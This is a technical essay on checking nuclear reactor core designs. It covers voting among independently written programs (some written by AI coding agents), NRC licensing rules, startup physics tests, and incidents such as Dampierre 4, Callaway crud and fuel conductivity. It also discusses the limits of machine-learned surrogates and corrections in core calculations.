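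Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need. An engineer who multiplies two very small failure probabilities therefore relies on an assumption that nobody can test.

### What diversity still buys

Knight and Leveson's programs were still much more reliable when they voted in groups of three. Single programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, and the groups had a rate of 0.00004, an improvement of nearly 20 times. Based on the individual programs' failure rates, the improvement would have been more than 600 times if they had failed independently. In the later experiments that Bishop reviews, the average gain from using three versions ranged from 4 times in the NASA study to as much as 58 times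 in a flight-control study with better programs and fewer shared faults.

AI systems make extra versions easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment by giving the original missile specification to AI coding agents from several companies. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed.

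Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity behind the shared faults in their experiment. Using different programming languages apparently made little difference. According to Shape of Code, the programs in each of the three languages had 424 to 426 coincident failures.

Using different AI models helps somewhat more. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30%, so running the same AI system again is a poor substitute for using a different checker.

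Core designers can stop and investigate whenever two calculations disagree, whereas a flight computer must choose an answer immediately. Bishop reports an experiment in which three programs for a reactor protection system ran on the same inputs. Researchers examined all three after any discrepancy and found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments, researchers counted a fault as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program, and they found 18 of 27 faults and 123 of 270. The experiments differed in other ways, but a majority can be wrong. If two codes with the same nuclear data disagree with a third that uses different data, engineers should find the cause before trusting the pair.

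Comparing results doesn't help if everyone works from the wrong requirements. In the original version of the reactor protection project, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote the programs, and every fault the comparison found came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Bishop suggests adding diversity at a higher level, with separate systems that protect the plant in different ways. Canada's CANDU reactors, for example, have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. The equivalent for a core design is to combine recalculation with another kind of check, such as measurements in the reactor or a review of the list of limits.

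### How much the NRC will recheck

US policy is moving towards more reliance on earlier reviews, at least for new reactor designs. In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300 on revising the NRC's regulations. According to the NRC, section 5(d) of the order calls for a faster route to approval for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has tested and that have proved able to function safely. Under this section, the NRC should look only at risks from the new commercial use, not those the departments have already addressed.

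The final rule of October 2026 puts this into effect. The NRC already required applicants with novel designs to show that the safety functions work. A new paragraph, 10 CFR 50.43(f), lets them cite an earlier authorization by either department as part of that evidence, and a similar change applies to the newer licensing rules in Part 53. Applicants must explain how the authorization satisfies each NRC requirement they use it for, and address any differences in the design, its functions, the site, the hazards or the safety assumptions.

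The rule is more cautious than the order. An NRC announcement, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), says the agency builds on existing evidence while independently evaluating the safety of commercial projects. After 136 public comments, the NRC clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement. In November it issued voluntary guidance on using earlier authorizations (Headwaters Wire, *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized*, 2026).

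The NRC proposed a much larger change in July 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the 553-page proposal as possibly the most consequential overhaul of reactor licensing in a generation.

#### For and against relying on earlier reviews

The best argument for the October rule is that a demonstration reactor provides measurements. A second calculation often shares inputs, data and methods with the first, while a reactor that has run safely tests all of them together. If the NRC does not repeat work that the departments did well, its staff can spend more time on highly uncertain questions. The required list of every difference also shows them where the old evidence may not apply.

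The president's orders of May 2025 told the NRC to finish approvals of new designs within 18 months. According to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026), this drew criticism that the administration was reducing the agency's independence. The deadline also leaves less time for confirmatory work. The NRC took 21 months to review Studsvik's two codes alone, although developers can get a code approved before they apply for a reactor licence.

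The Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated reactors. If the department's reviewers missed an error and the NRC does not look again, there may be nobody else to find it before the reactor runs. By the formula above, a second review that is far from independent can still remove almost half of the remaining risk.

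Whether the rule weakens safety will depend largely on what the staff do when they doubt an earlier finding. The order discourages them from reopening it, but the rule still requires the applicant to show compliance, which gives them grounds to question the finding. They have particular reason to ask about loading patterns. A demonstration reactor may test only one or a few patterns, perhaps at low burnup, and a commercial operator could later use a search program to find others with much less margin. The demonstration would be good evidence that the reactor's safety systems work, but much weaker evidence about the peaking factors in later cores.

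## Testing the finished core and correcting errors found later

The checks described so far apply to a calculated core. The operator still has to load the real core correctly and test whether it behaves as predicted. Crews check that each assembly is in its place, start the reactor at almost no power to measure a few quantities, and then map the power distribution as they raise power in stages. AEP, a US utility, followed this order when it restarted a reactor in 1983.

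### From loading to full power

Each assembly has its own number. Crews load the assemblies in a written sequence, then usually film the core from above and compare the numbers with the loading pattern. BSI's *Reload startup physics tests for pressurized water reactors*, the British edition of an international standard, excludes this visual check, so plants need a separate procedure for it.

The US standard for the measurements that follow is ANS's *Reload Startup Physics Tests for Pressurized Water Reactors* (2019), from the American Nuclear Society, also known as ANSI/ANS-19.6.1. It sets a minimum program for a reloaded core. A typical sequence is:

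1. **Critical boron concentration.** Operators withdraw the control rods and dilute the boron until the chain reaction just sustains itself. If the concentration differs from the prediction, the core may contain the wrong fuel or the wrong amount of absorber.
2. **Temperature coefficient.** They change the water temperature by a few degrees and record the change in reactivity.
3. **Control rod worth.** They measure one group of rods, the reference bank, by diluting the boron and inserting the bank to compensate. They then insert another bank fully and withdraw the reference bank until the reactor is critical again. The distance it moves gives the worth of the other bank.
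4. **Power maps.** Detectors inside the core show whether matching positions have matching power. Operators make further maps as power rises, often at 30 to 50% and again near full power.

According to ANS, to comply with an earlier edition of the standard, an operator had to use an accepted method, compare the results with criteria set beforehand, and document the comparison. Setting the criteria first prevents anyone from loosening them to fit a disappointing result.

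Test criteria are either review criteria or acceptance criteria. If a result misses a review criterion, engineers have to look for an explanation. Acceptance criteria are usually tied to the safety analysis or the plant's licence, so missing one raises doubt about whether the core may run as planned. ANS moved its discussion of the difference from an appendix into the main text in 2019. The international standard, ISO (2022), uses only review criteria.

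The table gives examples. The rod worth figures are Westinghouse's, from Westreich (1997), *Meeting with Union Electric and Westinghouse Electric Corporation*, and the others come from another US plant's test program.

| Quantity | Review criterion | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Boron concentration at full power | Within 50 ppm of the prediction | Within 100 ppm |
| Temperature coefficient | Within 3 pcm per °F | Negative in the operating range |
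| Worth of one bank | Within 15% or 100 pcm | |
| Worth of all measured banks together | | At least 90% of the prediction |
| Detector readings in matching positions | Within 10% | |

The 90% criterion is closely related to the reliability factor. If designers count on only 90% of the predicted rod worth when calculating the shutdown margin, the test shows whether the real rods provide at least that much. A designer who wants a smaller allowance therefore needs a stricter test.

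If a single bank misses its review criterion, Westinghouse requires a power map before the reactor exceeds 5% power. The miss suggests that the loaded core differs from the calculated one, though it doesn't prove that the total rod worth is wrong. The map can help show where the two cores differ. If a result misses an acceptance criterion, the operator generally has to show that the safety analysis still holds, or restrict operation until it does.

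These tests partly depend on the design calculation. Engineers convert detector signals into reactivity with a computer that uses delayed neutron data from the core's design report. An error in those data would affect the prediction and the instrument in the same way, and a basic check of the instrument could not reveal it. Westinghouse's engineers therefore also compared the reference bank's measured worth with the change in boron concentration during the dilution.

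### Monitoring through the cycle

Operators keep comparing predictions with measurements after startup. They track the boron concentration needed to keep the reactor critical and map the core's power distribution, typically about once a month. Between maps, detectors outside the vessel show roughly how power divides between the top and bottom of the core.

When something looks wrong, engineers can map the core more often. At Callaway, a plant in Missouri, engineers dealing with an unexpected power shift in 1997 mapped the core about every two weeks. They made one map on August 25, Westinghouse had a new calculation of the shutdown margin on August 27, and the plant updated its operating curves on August 29, after Westinghouse and the plant's operator had both verified the work.

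Developers also use the differences between prediction and measurement as validation data. They add each cycle's results to the data they use to calculate uncertainty factors, and some groups now train machine-learning models to correct the differences that remain. The measurements also need careful recording and processing. *Benchmark for Evaluation and Validation of Reactor Simulations (BEAVRS)* (Horelik, Herman and colleagues, 2017) records that a 2016 revision of the benchmark corrected a misprinted boron concentration and changed how the software aligned the detector readings.

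### Fuel in the wrong place: Dampierre 4

In April 2001, the French utility EDF was reloading unit 4 of its Dampierre plant after an unexpected mid-cycle shutdown, and the crew had to put the fuel back as it had been. *Potential risk of a criticality event during refuelling* (Laurioux and Deschamps, 2002) reports that the assembly for step 25 stayed behind in the fuel building. The rest of the sequence shifted, putting 113 assemblies in the wrong positions, according to *Wrong positioning of fuel assemblies in the reactor vessel during refuelling operations*, Laka's copy of the official event notice.

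The crew had loaded 24 assemblies correctly and 113 wrongly when they stopped, so they had probably filled 137 of the 157 positions in a reactor of this type.

The event did no harm. But EDF's analysis showed that under other conditions the misplaced fuel could have started a chain reaction in the open vessel, and further studies found that the instruments in use would not have detected the rise in power, Nuclear Engineering International reports. EDF expected such a reaction to have only limited consequences for workers nearby. The French regulator, ASN, asked for a detailed analysis of the causes and raised the event from level 1 to level 2 on the seven-level international scale. The member of parliament Robin-Rodrigo (2001) pointed out in *Question écrite n° 67667* that it was France's second level 2 event of the year, compared with two in all of 2000.

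The design was sound, so no review of it could have prevented this. Startup tests would have come too late, because the danger arose while the vessel was still open. Comparing each assembly's number with its position as it went in could have limited the error to one assembly, whereas a check only at the end would have found it 113 assemblies later.

Swapping two similar assemblies is harder to notice. In ANS (2013), someone asked whether the test that compares matching positions should also cover assemblies without detectors, which would make it better at finding misplaced fuel. The society replied that the test covers only matching detector positions. A swap far from any detector might therefore barely change the readings but still push a core with little margin over a peaking limit.

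### Deposits on hard-worked fuel: Callaway

Callaway started its fourth cycle normally, but power began to drift towards the bottom of the core when average burnup reached about 7 GWd per tonne. Early in each cycle, the control rod positions at which the reactor restarted agreed well with predictions. Later in the fourth and fifth cycles, the disagreement grew to more than 500 pcm, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-85* (1997).

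Union Electric, which ran the plant, worked out the probable cause with Westinghouse. Small bubbles formed on the hottest fuel, high in the core, where corrosion products from the cooling system built up in a layer called crud. Boiling inside the layer concentrated boron and lithium from the water until they formed a solid. The boron absorbed neutrons, so the upper core produced less power and the lower core produced more. Detectors showed dips in the neutron flux where the deposits were expected, and inspectors saw crud on the rods.

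Engineers describe such a shift with the axial offset:

axial offset = (power in top half − power in bottom half) / total power

Callaway's offset reached −15% in its ninth cycle, in 1997, which means the top half of the core was producing only about 42.5% of the power. This was the largest offset among the eight affected reactors listed by the NRC, which ranged from −3% to −15%.

The shift raised the local peaking factors and reduced the shutdown margin. The boron in the crud helped to hold down reactivity while the reactor was running, but it might dissolve after an emergency shutdown. The upper fuel was also more reactive than planned because it had burned less. Engineers assumed that all the boron would vanish instantly at shutdown, which reduced the calculated margin by 2,096 pcm. This assumption was very cautious, since the boron would take time to dissolve.

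#### How the operator responded

Union Electric cut power to 95% in July 1997 and to 70% in August. In September it cut power to 30% to try to make the crud release its boron, as had happened during an earlier power reduction. After 24 hours, only a quarter of the lithium-boron deposit had dissolved. When power returned to 70%, the crud reabsorbed about 70% of what it had released, and the axial offset worsened by several points. The engineers suspected that boron depleted by neutron absorption had left the crud and that fresh boron, which absorbs more strongly, had replaced it.

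By October 6, the calculated shutdown margin at 70% power was 1,476 pcm and falling by 3.7 pcm a day. At that rate, it would reach the 1,300 pcm limit in about seven weeks.

In a handout for a meeting with the NRC, Westinghouse acknowledged that the original core model was "no longer valid". To repair it, engineers added simulated boron to the upper part of selected fresh assemblies, at four strengths, and adjusted the amounts over the cycle until the calculated power matched the maps. The repaired model reproduced most assembly powers to within 2 or 3%. This was a reasonable way to represent the core as it was, but engineers could add the shift to the model only after measuring it.

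Westinghouse also proposed reducing the allowance on rod worth from 7% to 3%. For a core at full power, the calculated margin was 1,275 pcm with the old allowance and 1,467 pcm with the new one, so that core met the limit only with the new allowance. The company cited 36 measurements of individual banks over four cycles, all within the review criterion. In exchange, it would subtract the full predicted worth of the stuck rod, which gives a lower margin for any given allowance.

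The evidence for the 3% allowance was thin. Only four measurements of total rod worth were available, and one of them missed the prediction by more than 3%. With four observations, the factor *K* for a 95/95 limit is about 5.1, so even an unbiased code would need errors with a standard deviation below 0.6% to justify it. The measurements also came from startups, before crud had built up. The NRC reviewed the method, asked to see further margin calculations as the company made them, and later reported that the plant had relaxed the allowance on the basis of an approved Westinghouse report. Union Electric also changed the limits on how far operators could insert the rods.

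#### Could an earlier check have found it?

A second core code and the startup tests probably would not have revealed the problem before the fourth cycle. The second code's results would have matched the first's if it also left out the deposits, and the startup tests took place while the fuel was still clean. Only operation, or a combined model of boiling, chemistry and neutrons, could have revealed it.

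By the ninth cycle, however, engineers knew about it. The crud was worst on high-power assemblies, and Westinghouse's model placed it only on fresh ones. A search program therefore needs a limit on boiling or deposits, which the usual limits do not cover. Researchers have since linked core simulators to models of boiling and crud so engineers can estimate the shift before loading a pattern.

### An error in approved codes: fuel conductivity

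Fuel conducts heat less well as it burns, partly because of radiation damage and the build-up of fission products. At the same power, an older pellet is therefore hotter inside than a fresh one. A code that ignores this underestimates the heat stored in the fuel at the start of an accident, and therefore underestimates how hot the cladding could get if the reactor lost its cooling water.

Several fuel codes approved in the 1980s left the effect out because the measurements available at the time were inconclusive. The clearest evidence came from Halden, a research reactor in Norway where experimenters could place temperature sensors inside the fuel. In the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013), Paul Clifford of the NRC told the committee that the public Halden data from before 1990 went up to a burnup of about 40 GWd per tonne. But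 the NRC later allowed burnup up to 62 GWd per tonne in plants that still used the old codes. Clifford said the root cause was the use of codes well beyond their range of applicability.

#### How tuning hid the error

The error was harder to see because the old codes had passed comparisons with high-burnup fuel. Engineers can puncture a used rod and measure how much gas has escaped from the pellets. The amount depends on the fuel's temperature and on how quickly gas moves through it, which is hard to measure in a reactor. If a code calculated too low a temperature, developers could increase the speed of the gas in the code until the calculated release matched the measurement, without correcting the temperature.

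Ken Geelhood of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which develops the NRC's fuel code FRAPCON, confirmed that his team had to refit its gas model after correcting the conductivity. The old settings had compensated for temperatures that were probably too low. A benchmark on gas release alone could not have revealed this.

#### From the experiments to the plants

Specialists knew about the problem long before operators had to act on it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (1998) held an international seminar on fuel performance at high burnup and called the loss of conductivity an area of great importance. The NRC had its fuel code revised for burnup up to 65 GWd per tonne, including a new conductivity model. But it issued its warning to the industry, Information Notice 2009-23, only on October 8, 2009, according to an NRC list of notices. It added a supplement in October 2012.

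In December 2011, Westinghouse told the NRC that the effect could raise the peak cladding temperature at one plant by more than 100 °F (56 °C) in the worst loss-of-coolant accident. The limit is 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). In February 2012, the NRC asked 11 plants for new analyses because their reported peaks were already above 2,000 °F, and sent copies of the request to 23 others that used the same Westinghouse models. It gave the 11 plants about a month to reply and said its staff would recommend operating restrictions if the answers did not show compliance.

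By February 2013 the NRC had received 50 to 60 reports, with estimates of the effect ranging from little or none to 200 or 300 °F. An increase of 300 °F would take a plant from 2,000 °F to well above the limit.

Vendors responded at different speeds. GE and Westinghouse had replaced their old fuel codes for boiling water reactors by 2013. For pressurized water reactors, AREVA was moving to a newer code or adding penalties to the old results, while Westinghouse was still preparing a replacement. Several operators promised new accident analyses between 2015 and 2017, but NRC staff warned that such commitments could change.

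Startup tests and core monitoring could not have revealed the error, because power reactors do not measure the temperature inside a pellet, but two of the earlier checks could have. A strict range of applicability would have limited the old codes to burnups below about 40 GWd per tonne until someone provided more data. Once FRAPCON had the new conductivity model, recalculating high-burnup fuel with it should have shown a difference in temperature. The NRC used FRAPCON to audit new codes, but the old ones stayed approved.

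### How an error reaches every user

An NRC information notice requires no action or reply, although operators must take industry experience into account. Two sets of regulations go further.

The first, 10 CFR 50.46, applies to the analysis of loss-of-coolant accidents. At least once a year, operators must report any error that affects the calculated cladding temperature, with an estimate of its effect. If the error is significant, they must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. An error is significant if it changes the peak cladding temperature by more than 50 °F. Several smaller errors are also significant if their absolute values add up to more than 50 °F. Errors of +30 and −30 °F therefore still trigger the 30-day report, so an operator can't use one error to offset another. If the corrected result violates a limit, such as 2,200 °F for peak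 cladding temperature, that is itself a reportable event.

The second, Part 21, also covers suppliers. The eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* requires them, with limited exceptions, to evaluate within 60 days of finding a deviation whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. A small supplier may not know how each customer uses its product. It must then inform the purchasers or affected plants so that they can do the evaluation, according to the NRC's *Reporting of Defects + Noncompliance Revised Supporting Statement*.

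An error in a vendor's code can therefore affect the whole fleet, and it is handled in three steps. The vendor evaluates the error and tells the NRC or its customers. Each operator then estimates the effect at its own plant, which may be 20 °F at one plant and 200 °F at another. Finally, the NRC decides how urgently each plant must act. The process depends on the vendor knowing who uses which version of the code, and on someone recognizing the problem as an error. Chris Jackson of the NRC told the advisory committee that people interpret "error" and "important to safety" differently.

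#### Requiring developers to look

These duties begin only after someone finds a problem. When the NRC approved GE's new fuel code, PRIME, it added a condition that makes the company look for problems. Every five years, GE's fuel business must send the NRC a letter that lists new data and shows whether the data change the code's accuracy or uncertainties. If they do, the NRC can reopen its review. Clifford expected to put a similar condition on future fuel codes.

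The advisory committee disagreed about this. William Shack called it a great idea because it puts the responsibility on the companies that own the codes. Sam Armijo feared perpetual requalification, with piles of trivial data arriving every five years. Graham Wallis, a consultant to the committee, worried that it would discourage research, since every new finding would create more work. The burden depends largely on how the staff handle the letters. A letter that reports a few new fuel rods and no change in accuracy is a small burden compared with missing an effect of 200 °F, but a full reanalysis after every experiment would be wasteful.

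The alternative is to put a time limit on code approvals, which an international review of the NRC had recommended considering. Armijo preferred this if the period was much longer than five years, and agreed when Wallis suggested 20. With a time limit, engineers would have to re-examine an old code even if nobody had noticed a problem, but 20 years is longer than the time between the early Halden results and the 2009 notice.

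Neither approach requires a plant to switch to a better code once one exists. The licences of plants with GE reactors cite a single GE document, and after the NRC approves a revision to it, operators can use the new methods without amending their licences. Many other plants' licences name particular codes, and the NRC finds it hard to withdraw an approval that those plants rely on for every reload. Clifford proposed asking vendors to include a plan for retiring the old code in the topical report for its replacement, so that the NRC could approve the replacement and the retirement plan together.

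## Using machine-learned models inside the calculation

The old fuel codes gave wrong temperatures because the industry used them at burnups beyond the range of the measurements they were based on. Machine-learned models can fail in the same way, because developers fit them to examples and their predictions may be far off for a core unlike those examples. How much this matters for safety depends on what engineers use the model for.

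| Use of the model | What an error can do | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate that screens patterns before an approved code recalculates them | Waste computing time or lose a good pattern | The recalculation |
| Correction to an approved code's prediction | Make the margin look larger than it is | Measurements during the cycle |
| Replacement for the approved code | Let an unsafe core pass | Independent recalculation, startup tests and monitoring |

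### Screening patterns with a surrogate

Westinghouse's *Advanced Core Engine (ACE) for Loading Pattern Optimization* describes a surrogate the company already uses. Developers train it on the inputs and results of thousands of runs of a validated core code, such as ANC or POLCA. For a new loading pattern, ACE predicts quantities such as the power distribution, the boron concentration and the peaking factor for the hottest rod in milliseconds, while the full code takes minutes. A search program uses these predictions to look for good patterns within limits the engineer sets.

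Blue Wave AI Labs has built a similar platform for boiling water reactors. According to NAYGN's *AI x Nuclear Webinar*, the platform combines neural networks with a search program and connects to the core simulators that plants already use.

Westinghouse does not specify the final check on a pattern from ACE, but it says that ACE complements its existing design tools rather than replacing them. Under the US practice described earlier, engineers would have to recalculate the chosen pattern with an approved code, which must supply the values for the safety case, and complete the rest of the reload checklist. Westinghouse staff presented ACE at an NRC symposium in March 2025, according to NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, but this does not mean that NRC has approved it.

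#### How a search finds the surrogate's errors

The optimizer's curse also applies to surrogates. A search favours patterns that the surrogate mistakenly scores well. It also tends to move away from the training examples, as in the fuel assembly problem studied by Lee and colleagues, and the surrogate's errors are usually larger there.

Suppose the approved code would give the candidate patterns peaking factors with a mean of 1.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the surrogate's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. If a search screens 100,000 patterns and takes the one with the lowest prediction, the surrogate will predict about 1.36 for it on average, while the approved code will give about 1.40. That is still much better than the average of 1.60 for a random pattern. But if the limit were 1.38, the pattern would pass according to the surrogate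 and fail according to the approved code.

Engineers can deal with this by alternating between the surrogate and the code:

1. Train the surrogate on patterns that the approved code has calculated.
2. Search with the surrogate and keep, say, the best 50 patterns.
3. Recalculate those 50 with the approved code.
4. Add the results to the training data and retrain the surrogate.
5. Repeat until the two agree closely on the best patterns, then choose among them using only the code's values.

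Each round adds training data in the region where the search found errors. This is practical because engineers can run the code on any pattern, whereas they can measure only the cores they load.

One weakness of the procedure is that nobody recalculates a good pattern if the surrogate wrongly scores it as bad. This costs the operator money but does not affect safety, and engineers can estimate how often it happens by recalculating a random sample of the rejected patterns.

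The other weakness does affect safety, because a surrogate that imitates a code well also reproduces the code's errors, and recalculating with the same code cannot reveal them. The surrogate's speed also lets the search compare far more patterns. The most favourable of a million independent errors is on average about 4.9 standard deviations from zero, compared with 3.24 for 1,000. An allowance that was large enough for slower searches may therefore be too small for a search with a surrogate, even if an approved code recalculates every selected pattern.

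### Correcting an approved code's prediction

A learned correction leaves the approved code in place and adjusts its results to match past measurements. *A Methodology for Thermal Limit Bias Predictability through Artificial Intelligence* (Tunga, Mueterthies and Nistor, 2026) applies this approach to a boiling water reactor. All three authors work for Blue Wave, which sells a version of the model.

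While such a reactor is running, a core monitoring system combines a core simulator with readings from neutron detectors inside the core. Operators compare the resulting "online" values with the limits. Designers planning a future cycle have only the simulator's "offline" values, because no detector readings exist yet.

The two sets of values can differ by several percent, and the gap changes during a cycle and from one cycle to the next, so designers leave extra room below the limits. With too much room, the plant buys more fuel or higher enrichment than it needs, while with too little, operators may have to rearrange the control rods or reduce power partway through the cycle.

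#### Data, model and test

Tunga and colleagues studied the limit on heat produced per length of fuel rod. The monitoring system tracks this with a ratio:

MFLPD = highest actual heat per length / limit on heat per length

The ratio must stay below 1. The system calculates it for each node, and operators watch the highest value in the core.

The data came from 11 cycles at one reactor. The model is a convolutional neural network, a type originally developed for images, which combines information from neighbouring positions. It takes the simulator's three-dimensional maps of the offline ratio and of the power in each node, compresses them in three stages, expands them again, and produces a corrected map of the ratio. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between the corrected map and the online map.

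To test the model, the team removed each of the five most recent cycles from the data in turn, trained on the others, and predicted the removed cycle. The table gives the gap between the highest predicted value and the highest online value, as a percentage of the limit.

| Test cycle | Average gap, offline | Average gap, corrected | Largest gap, offline | Largest gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
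| A | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| C | 3.9 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| D | 5.1 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| E | 4.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 4.0 |

The correction reduced the average gap by 72% and the largest gap by 52%. It helped in every cycle, which is good evidence that the gap follows patterns a model can learn.

In most of these tests, however, the training data included cycles that came after the test cycle. A designer never has such data, and they may have helped the model because consecutive cycles share much of their fuel. Only the test on cycle E, the most recent, matches real use. The correction reduced that cycle's average gap by 82%, the best result of the five, so the later data probably do not explain the model's success. But this evidence comes from a single cycle at one plant, and the cycle was still running at the time.

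#### How much margin the result supports

A margin has to cover large errors, so the largest gaps are a better guide than the averages. We can estimate a rough limit with the tolerance method described earlier, treating the largest gap in each cycle as one observation. For five observations, the factor *K* is about 4.2, which gives a 95/95 limit of about 11.6% without the correction and 5.6% with it. On these figures, designers could justify cutting the allowance by about half, but not by 72%.

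Even this estimate assumes that the largest gaps are normally distributed and that the five tests are independent, although their training data overlapped heavily. The published gaps also do not show whether each prediction was too high or too low. Designers need to know how often the corrected value is too low, because only that error can make a design that exceeds a limit appear to meet it.

The online values also come from a simulation, which the monitoring system adjusts to fit the detector readings. If a detector drifts, the online value may be wrong, and a model trained on it will learn the error.

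#### Constellation's use of the tools

Constellation, a US operator, began testing Blue Wave's tools at its Peach Bottom and Limerick plants in 2022. The US Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024) describes the project, part of a $6 million effort that the department supported.

One of the tools looks for faulty detectors. If too many detectors fail, the reactor has to reduce power or shut down. In 2023, the tool identified several detectors at Limerick's second reactor that seemed to be out of calibration, and the plant stopped using them. At the next calibration, operators confirmed that the readings had been wrong. This is a stronger test than agreement with old data, because the tool identified the detectors before operators checked them.

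Constellation also uses the tools to predict how much fuel to buy and how to arrange it. Its staff worked with Blue Wave on predicting the thermal limit gap and co-wrote a paper listed in the American Nuclear Society's conference programme *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Jason Murphy, Constellation's vice president for nuclear fuels, said the tools complement traditional engineering practices.

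Blue Wave estimates that its tools have saved Constellation more than $1.6 million per reactor per year, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The company also projected savings of nearly $80 million if all 32 US boiling water reactors adopted the tools within three years. These may be the same estimate in two forms, since they agree if reactors adopt the tools at a steady rate and so use them for an average of half the three years. Neither figure separates the savings on fuel from those on downtime and staff time.

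#### Spending the improvement on thinner margins

Tunga and colleagues say that better predictions would let plants reduce their design margins. Whether this makes a plant less safe depends on what the margin was protecting against.

The case for thinning this margin is that it mainly protects the operating plan. Operators must keep the monitored values within the limits whatever the designer predicted. If the prediction is too low, the monitoring system shows the core approaching the limit, and operators move control rods or reduce power. The error reduces electricity output but does not damage fuel. An accurate prediction with a small margin can also be as likely to keep the core within its limits as a poor prediction with a large margin.

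But the old margin also covered problems nobody had thought of. Suppose designers used to keep the predicted peak at 88% of the limit and, with the correction, now aim for 94%. If something unforeseen, such as deposits on the fuel, raises the local power by 8%, the core designed to 88% reaches 95% of the limit and the one designed to 94% exceeds it. The operators then depend on the detectors to reveal the problem in time, and a fault in those detectors could affect both the online values and the correction trained on them.

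Cores designed with thinner margins may also differ from the 11 cycles in the training data. If a search program uses the corrected values, it will favour patterns for which the correction is too optimistic. An operator could reduce the margin in steps, recording each prediction before the cycle starts and taking the next step only if the online values stay within the expected range.

A correction used only for planning is like a search program because approved methods still have to show that the core meets its limits. If an operator used the corrected value in the safety analysis, the correction would become part of the method of evaluation, and the change would probably need NRC approval.

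Engineers can limit the harm from a wrong correction by capping how much it can change the code's result. With a 3% cap, even a wildly wrong output from the network can shift the result by at most 3%. A model that replaces the code can't be capped this way, because there is no code result to measure its output against.

Developers can also use a machine-learned model to correct a formula instead of a code. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026) does this for the critical heat flux, the heat flux at which a film of steam forms on a rod. It combines an established formula with a network that predicts the formula's error.

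### Replacing the approved code

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a nuclear regulator approving a learned model to replace the evaluation code for a reactor core. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues found in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that plants used AI only for work unrelated to safety. They expected extra requirements for AI that designs a plant or sets its technical specifications.

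The closest precedent is the use of fitted formulas to predict critical heat flux. No code can calculate it reliably from basic physics, so vendors fit formulas to experiments and regulators approve the formulas for a stated range. The NRC's *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* sets out a generic safety case for judging such models. A neural network is also a formula fitted to data, but it has far more adjustable parameters, which makes its behaviour between data points harder to predict.

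An international benchmark tested how well learned models do this job. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei et al., 2025) reports results for 48 models from 31 institutions, including Westinghouse, Framatome and the NRC. The teams trained their models on 24,579 measurements from heated tubes, collected over 60 years, and the organizers tested the models on 560 measurements that the teams had not seen.

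Within the range of the training data, the best models' errors were two to three times smaller than those of the standard lookup table, which engineers had built from the same measurements. About 250 of the blind measurements lay outside that range, mostly in wider tubes. The models' errors were significantly larger there, and they generally grew more for neural networks than for models built from decision trees. The best models still had about half the table's error in the wider tubes, but a developer without the blind measurements could not have known which models those were.

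The organizers also varied one input at a time. Where there were no measurements, the models disagreed widely, even at some points within the overall range of the data. A range of applicability that lists only a minimum and maximum for each input would miss these gaps. It is better to check whether a new case lies inside the smallest convex shape that encloses all the data, because this catches untested combinations at the edges. This check can still miss a gap in the middle of the data, so engineers would also need to check how close the nearest measurements are to the new case.

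These measurements came from simple tubes, whereas a core contains bundles of rods with spacers and uneven power. The organizers plan to test whether models can transfer what they learn from tubes to more complex shapes. The results so far support using learned models where data are dense, but they do not show that a learned model could safely replace a core code for every pattern a search might produce.

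### What regulators have said

The NRC began checking in June 2023 whether its rules could cope with AI. The resulting assessment, published in October 2024, examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found the existing framework generally sufficient, with some areas that may need clearer guidance, according to the NRC. (NRC web pages now call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026, as NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.)

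The finding is plausible for core design, because the rules on methods of evaluation and quality assurance apply whether or not a method uses machine learning. But rules can cover a method without specifying what evidence would be enough. The assessment identified 71 guides with potential gaps, in eight categories. One category, "special computations", concerns AI used for calculations and predictions. Dennis (2025) told a symposium, in *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness*, that existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily fill the gaps.

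In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published joint principles for AI. They recommend starting from established safety engineering, considering how people will work with the system, and managing it throughout its life. The care a system needs depends on how serious its failure would be and how independently it acts. The regulators also say that no method exists for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail.

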